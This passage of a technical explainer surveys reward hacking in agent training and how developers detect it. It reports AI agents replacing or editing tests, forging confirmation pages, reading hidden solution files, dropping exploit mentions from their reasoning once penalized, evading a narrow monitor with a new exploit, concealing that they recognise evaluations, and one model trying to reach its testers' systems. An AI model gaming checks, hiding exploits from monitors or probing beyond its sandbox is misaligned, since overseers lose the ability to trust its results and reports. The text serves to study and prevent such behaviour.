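In both experiments, training preserved a bad process because the outcome was acceptable. Qwen3-4B kept replacing tests because some of the answers that replaced them were correct, and GPT-4o-mini probably kept considering special cases because its final answers were honest. Even accurate labels can't prevent this if they cover only the final answer.

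### Penalties on written reasoning

Google avoids penalizing suspicious reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which accompanied Dragan and Popa (2026) in October 2026, gives an example of why. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, while the share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

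The model was not becoming more honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), according to which features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If exploits increased by the same proportion, unmentioned ones became about four times as common:

$$\frac{1.26\times0.364}{0.112}\approx4.1$$

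The model's mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. However, there was only one small run of each kind, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its exploits at the end.

Developers risk losing evidence of exploits when they train an agent against stating them. If an agent writes that it will open a confirmation page instead of paying, a monitor can easily flag the attempt. After such training, the agent may still open the page without saying so.

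Preference pairs could have the same effect, because the DPO loss covers the reasoning as well as the action. If the developer finds exploits by searching the reasoning for confessions, the rejected attempts will contain confessions, and some of the preferred ones will be exploits the agent didn't confess to. Dropping attempts with confessions also lets these silent exploits earn reward. It would be safer to label attempts by what the agent did, using records such as the order database. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss might also help, but neither experiment tested this.

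### Prompts that permit the exploit

A developer can instead tell the agent during training that the exploit is allowed, and remove the permission afterwards. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The agent learns to use the exploit in response to an instruction, so it might not do so when the instruction is missing.

The permission also leaves the model less to learn from each exploit. Suppose it raises the probability of an exploit from 2% to 80%. The slope of the exploit's log-probability with respect to its logit then falls from 0.98 to 0.20, so each exploit changes the model less when it is trained to imitate a fixed set of attempts. In online training, the agent will also use the exploit more often, so the method works only if the agent learns to use it only when the prompt permits it.

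The experiment with GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. The model produced its answers under an instruction that encouraged exploits but was then trained on them under a neutral prompt, so it learned to consider exploits without being asked. If the agent makes its attempts under such an instruction, the update should include it too.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests several permissive prompts on *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic task where the model can rewrite its own test. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, used exploits 4.7% of the time. Online training without any countermeasure raised this to more than half of its answers. The best permissive prompt reduced exploit use but did not eliminate it.

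The permissive prompt did much better when only half of the problems had the loophole, matching the best method in the study at both limiting exploits and solving problems. Some of the learned behavior carried over to other tasks. After training with the permissive prompt on problems that all had the loophole, the models hard-coded the expected answers in 23% of their solutions to a set of LeetCode problems, compared with 8.8% before training. The results varied widely between the three training runs.

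A permissive prompt limited wider misbehavior in Jose and Stastny's experiment, and it may be more useful for that than for preventing the exploit itself. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, although Ward and colleagues used one beforehand to identify promising prompts.

### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues' own method lets the model learn the exploit in a part that they later delete. It works as follows:

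1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on, and leave the rewards unchanged.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, update only the set to be deleted, with double strength. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the kept set switched on, in an environment without the loophole.
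5. After training, delete the other set.

If *M* is 1 for a flagged attempt and 0 for any other, and *g* is the ordinary update to each set, the two updates are

$$\text{kept set: }(1-M)\,g\qquad\qquad\text{deleted set: }(1+M)\,g$$

The strengths always add up to 2. If flagged attempts had less total influence than unflagged ones, the model would learn to prefer attempts that evade the monitor. The monitor determines only where the model learns an exploit, so evading it earns no extra reward.

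Ward and colleagues penalized exploits on *Countdown-Code* using a monitor that detected only one kind, replacing the test with one that always passes. The penalty eliminated that exploit, but the model learned another that the monitor couldn't detect. In about 26% of its answers, the model removed the part of the test that checks whether each number appears exactly once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model wasn't exploiting the test.

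With gradient routing, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of its answers before one set was deleted. After the deletion, exploits of all kinds appeared in 1.6% of answers, below the initial 4.7%, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets learned from every attempt, deleting one still left exploits in about 22% of answers, so the low exploit rate depended on the routing.

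Undetected exploits update both sets, so it is less clear why the kept set did not learn them. In this experiment, training may have put little pressure on the model to find other exploits once it had one that worked. That can't explain all the results, because in some smaller experiments the model kept using undetected exploits during training and still lost them after the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that the set to be deleted may learn features common to many exploits, but they call their evidence for this weak.

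They also tested the method on an agent by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate coding trajectories. Half of the trajectories contained reward hacking, but they labeled only a fifth of those as exploits. The evaluation used 99 new tasks, each allowing up to 64 turns. When prompted to subvert the task, the agent trained with gradient routing never did. An agent trained on perfectly filtered data did so about 30% of the time, roughly as often as the model did before this training, so filtering out the exploits did not remove the model's existing tendency.

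Developers don't always want a model to refuse an instruction to subvert the task. Without that instruction, the result was less impressive, because most methods had exploit rates below about 5%. These included the version that added both sets of neurons but did no routing, which also solved more tasks correctly than the version with routing. Each method had only one training run.

Gradient routing has other weaknesses. If the model uses exploits in every attempt, it has no legitimate successes to learn from. Some useful skills may end up in the deleted neurons, and the loophole-free environment in step 4 can be hard to build. In tests on six small environments, leaving out that step reduced performance to almost zero in two and below the starting model's in another. Ward and colleagues also deliberately chose settings where penalties fail, and their online experiments used simple monitors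 and single answers rather than long trajectories. Their results therefore don't show how often the method would outperform a penalty in ordinary agent training.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mostly on whether the developer can close the loophole, how the agent gets its training data and how easily it could fool the monitor.

| Situation | Measure to try first |
|---|---|
| The loophole is known and can be closed | Repair the environment and discard the affected attempts |
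| Stored attempts, with exploits visible in the logs | Drop every attempt that tried an exploit, including those that then succeeded honestly |
| Stored attempts from an agent that already uses the exploit | Pair the exploit with an honest success that begins the same way |
| Online training with a monitor that is hard to fool | Penalize the action, not the reasoning |
| Online training with a probe of internal activations | Screen attempts, and accept many false alarms |
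| Online training with a monitor that misses whole kinds of exploit | Gradient routing, if the developer can modify the model |
| No reliable monitor | A permissive prompt, with easier tasks mixed in |

The row on preference pairs is based on how the DPO loss works, not on an experiment. A developer can also combine measures, for example by repairing known loopholes and using a monitor for the rest. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, no measure removed all exploits without reducing performance somewhat.

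The developer should keep a separate check out of training, whichever monitor is used there. A second language model is a poor choice for this check. In three of the runs with the Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A query to the shop's order database would be much harder to fool with a reassuring explanation.

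## Testing the trained agent for learned shortcuts

Suppose a shopping agent passed 32% of its tasks before training and passes 62% now. It may have learned to shop, to forge confirmation pages, or both. If the test shop has the same loophole as the training shop, the score can't show which, because the checker gives a forged page and a real purchase the same credit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to get the score. To check this, the developer has to test the agent where the shortcut no longer works, or where using it leaves a trace.

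### Four success rates

The most informative test runs the agent before and after training, each time with the loophole open and with it closed. Let the developer use the same 200 shopping tasks throughout, and close the loophole by having the checker read the order database. The results might follow one of three patterns:

| What the agent learned | Before, open | Before, closed | After, open | After, closed |
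|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 32% | 30% | 62% | 60% |
| Exploit | 32% | 30% | 62% | 30% |
| Both | 32% | 30% | 62% | 45% |

With *O* for the success rate in the open shop and *C* for the rate in the closed one, the gain in the ordinary score splits into two parts:

$$O_{\text{after}}-O_{\text{before}}=\left(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}\right)+\left[(O_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{after}})-(O_{\text{before}}-C_{\text{before}})\right]$$

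The first part is the gain in skill, and the part in square brackets is the increase in points the agent gets from the loophole. In the last row, each contributes 15 points. The runs before training are necessary because the starting model may already use the loophole, which here gives it 2 points.

With 200 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The growth in the gap is calculated from four rates, so its standard error is about 6.7 points if the attempts are independent. Growth of 15 points would probably be distinguishable from noise, but growth of 5 points would not.

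Two generations of a commercial model show the mixed pattern. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested coding agents for Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In one condition, the agents had no Git history and almost no internet access, so they could not look up the known fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, these restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 76.3% to 76.1% and Opus 4.8's from 91.2% to 82.0%. The newer model's lead shrank from 15 points to 6. The two models differ in more than one round of training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the change between them. Blocking the internet may also have removed some legitimate help, such as documentation.

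Shao and colleagues call the difference between the open and closed scores the Mislead gap. In five selected cases, it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest appears to be the difference between the average score of attempts that closely matched a source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining attempts (0.403). Those two groups may differ in other ways, so this gap is less certain than one measured by a rerun.

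### Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one

Closing a loophole shows what the agent can do without it, but not whether a particular success depended on it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used a stricter test. They trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on math problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. Then they replaced it with a wrong answer. A model that copies the number will fail this test, even if it could have solved the problem with the number removed.

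For another loophole, where the checker accepted any negative number, they regraded the answers with a corrected checker. In both cases, an answer counted as an exploit if it earned the reward with the loophole but not under the changed conditions.

A developer could do the same in the warehouse example by writing the wrong warehouse in the leaked file. If the agent reports that warehouse, it has almost certainly relied on the file, however convincing its reasoning. The test doesn't reveal the agent's intent, since an agent that used the file only to double-check its work might also change a correct answer to match it.

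The written reasoning is often no help. In one example from the study, the model's reasoning first reached a wrong result and switched to the leaked answer at the end, which looked like honest self-correction. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reasoning the model needed. Their score, called TRACE but unrelated to the credit method of that name, works as follows:

1. Cut off the model's reasoning at several points.
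2. Make it answer at once from each point, several times for math problems.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that it has written.
4. Take the area under the curve.

If a model that copies scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, the area under its score curve is 0.94. If a model that works the problem out scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at the same points, the area is 0.33. A response counts as suspicious if its area is larger than the starting model's average area.

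In tests of one 3-billion-parameter model, this score reached an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of nearly 1.0 on math and 0.6 on code. Much larger models that read the reasoning reached about 0.7 on math and less than 0.1 on code. The method fails if the model writes no reasoning, and it can raise false alarms if training makes the model ramble after it has reached the answer. The threshold is too high if the starting model used the exploit before training. All of these experiments used single answers, so the score would need adapting for an agent whose attempts take many turns and end in an order rather than a short answer.

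### Planting optional shortcuts

The tests above require the developer to know the loophole. To look for a more general habit of taking shortcuts, the developer can plant new ones in tasks that the agent can do honestly, and count how often the agent uses them. Thaman's benchmark did this with files of precomputed answers.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, hid the shortcuts in data. An agent had to build a model that predicts a target from 50 numbers, and it could repeatedly check its score on a public test set. The agent never saw a held-out set without the shortcut. There were three families of task:

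- **Entity overlap:** many rows come from the same user or device, and each such entity adds its own fixed amount to the target. The same entities appear in the training and public test data, so the agent can look up an entity's average instead of predicting it. The held-out set has only new entities.
- **Near-duplicates:** each public test row has close copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so copying beats prediction. The held-out rows have no copies.
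- **No signal:** the labels are coin flips, so honest accuracy is 50%. An agent can do better on the public test only by fitting its particular labels.

Seven agents each did 180 runs, and two model judges decided whether each final solution relied on the shortcut. On average, the judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% where there was no signal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. However, more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and its rate among the rest was 46.8%.

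In half of the runs, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and similar problems. This lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, four agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request and 55.6% without).

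The judges also had to count ordinary optimization that happened to rely on the shortcut, so the 57.1% is not a rate of deliberate cheating. Averaging the target by group is a common technique in data science, and the sample log in the instructions listed "try target mean by group" as an experiment, although it marked it as discarded. The runs with the warning are therefore better evidence that agents ignore a known problem, and their rate of 54.0% is still high. Prasad and colleagues also found that most agents named the shortcut or questioned their method in the large majority of runs that both judges flagged.

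The held-out scores agree with the judges' labels, but the judges had seen those scores, so the agreement is not independent evidence. On the two prediction tasks, the median error rose by 1.005 from the public to the held-out set in flagged runs, and by 0.012 in the others.

### Exploits that the environment records

A developer can avoid relying on judges by planting shortcuts whose use software can detect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put a layer of software between the agent and a text game. Every action passes through this layer, which gives the agent a simulated file system with tools for listing, reading and writing files. For each planted exploit, a fixed function returns 1 if the current action triggers it and 0 otherwise. The benchmark has four kinds:

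| Planted exploit | What the software detects | Average rate, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | The agent reads the file with the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | The agent makes a move that only the bug allows | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | The agent reads them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's reminders | The agent writes text that the opponent will see | 3.8% |

In Wordle, for example, the planted bug accepts a word that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. The benchmark also reports the agent's win rate in games where it used no exploit, which helps distinguish an honest agent from one that can't find the bug. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solutions but used bugs in 28% of cases, so a developer who planted only solution files would have thought it safe.

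In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row while keeping the whole history in their context. A model often played several games before it found the file with the solution. Once it had used the file, it almost always used it again.

The models' weights did not change between games, so the behavior that Roth and colleagues call addictive is repetition within one context, not an effect of training. The model could see where the file was and that reading it had worked. Differences between runs could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose a model never finds the file in half of the runs and reads it in 90% of games in the other half. The overall rate is then 45%, but the rate after a first exploit is 90%, even if using the file once does not affect the next game.

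To measure the effect of training, a developer should start every test in a fresh context. Ten games in one context provide much less evidence than ten separate runs, because the agent's first exploit largely determines how it plays the remaining games.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. The reference solution and tests were in a folder called "admin", and the operating system recorded every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning about unintended solutions, and in none after an instruction not to read solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning (59.8%) than without one (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade reading the folder.

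A recorded access proves that the agent opened a file, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The folder's printed description explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid agents to read them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The software counted this as an exploit, the same as copying without telling the user.

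### New names, sites and tasks

An agent can also learn habits that work only in the shop where it trained. For example, the habit of always buying the first laptop in the list stops working when the order of the listings changes.

Even changing the names of the actions can expose a habit. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, trained models to imitate successful trajectories, then renamed actions such as "click" while keeping their descriptions and effects. The scores before and after training cover all three patterns:

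| Model and environment | Before, original names | Before, new names | After, original names | After, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, WebShop | 9.6 | 9.6 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, ScienceWorld | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, ALFWorld | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 |

The scores for new names are averages over two sets of names. The WebShop agent mostly learned the task, the ScienceWorld agent learned both the task and the names, and the ALFWorld agent's gain almost disappeared with the new names. Some agents kept typing the old commands even after the environment had repeatedly rejected them. Memorizing a command inflates the score in a similar way to an exploit, but it isn't one, because the agent still does the task.

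A developer who checks only the original score can also keep the wrong version of an agent. Gu and colleagues followed one model through eight passes over its training data. Its score on a database task at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the score with the new names later recovered.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on redesigned websites. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, with the same tasks in every design. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on the oldest design raised its success rate on that design from 22.0% to 23.0%, but lowered it on a modern design from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training the original model on five designs instead raised its success rate on the sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) tests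 agents on benchmarks where both the sites and the tasks are new.

A lower score on new sites doesn't prove that the agent learned an exploit, since it may only have memorized a layout. A high score doesn't rule out an exploit either, because an agent that learned to edit its tests can do so in any project where it has access to them.

### Grading again with an independent checker

The developer can also regrade the existing attempts with a checker that wasn't used in training. In the shop, this could be a query to the order database. For programming tasks, it could be a set of hidden tests, as in *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by the gap between results on visible and held-out tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

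Regrading measures how often an agent did the work honestly, while rerunning it without the exploit measures whether it can. On SWE-bench Pro, Jain's AI auditor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Counting those as failures would have lowered its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When the model had to work without the leaked fixes, it scored 73.0%, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it looked up the fix without doing so. An agent may keep using an exploit it no longer needs, and it would then look harmless in the four-rate test.

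Testers can also repair a single flaw in the agent's output, leave the rest unchanged, and grade it again. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an agent prepares a report on orders and earns the fraction of listed orders that it marks as complete. It can raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the list. If it completes three of six required orders and removes the others, it scores 1, but restoring them lowers the score to 0.5. An exploit counts as successful in this study only if such a repair lowers the score. Comparing the scores before and after the repair distinguishes attempts that originally scored the same, without running the agent again.

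When the two checkers disagree, someone needs to find out why. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports "unearned passes", not all of which were reward hacking. In one, the agent placed its tests in the wrong file. In another, it claimed to have verified an artwork's place in a list, but the page it had fetched contained only the introduction.

Model judges also make mistakes here. In a hand-labeled sample, the judge that Shao and colleagues used found 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest ones. If training changes how the agent writes, the judge may miss a different share of exploits afterwards, so the developer should compare its verdicts with human labels on attempts from both before and after training.

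### Unfamiliar exploits and agents that notice tests

Planted shortcuts may differ from those an agent would find in training. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first exploits came within the first quarter of the attempt, whereas in the BenchShield corpus of public runs the median came 60% of the way through. The tasks and models differ, but a labeled folder of answers is probably easier to find than most real flaws. The ranking of models also depends on the type of shortcut. Of four models Roth and colleagues compared, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but used the fewest exploits on ImpossibleBench.

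Some exploits would leave no trace in a planted file. In one probe by Shao and colleagues, an agent tried about 200,000 random seeds until it could reproduce the environment's random numbers, then made the best choice in every round. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

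Agents may also recognize that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK institute, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An agent that suspects a test might avoid the planted shortcut and still use exploits elsewhere. A test can also prompt an agent to look for a shortcut it might not seek elsewhere. In one of Jain's coding tasks, the agent could not reproduce a reported bug because the installed program was too new. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug, which pushed it towards looking for the published fix.

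A developer can partly avoid this problem by using attempts from the last stage of training as the open condition, since nobody staged them as a test. The closed condition should then differ only in ways the agent can't see. Moving the shop's checker to the order database meets this requirement, because every page looks the same.
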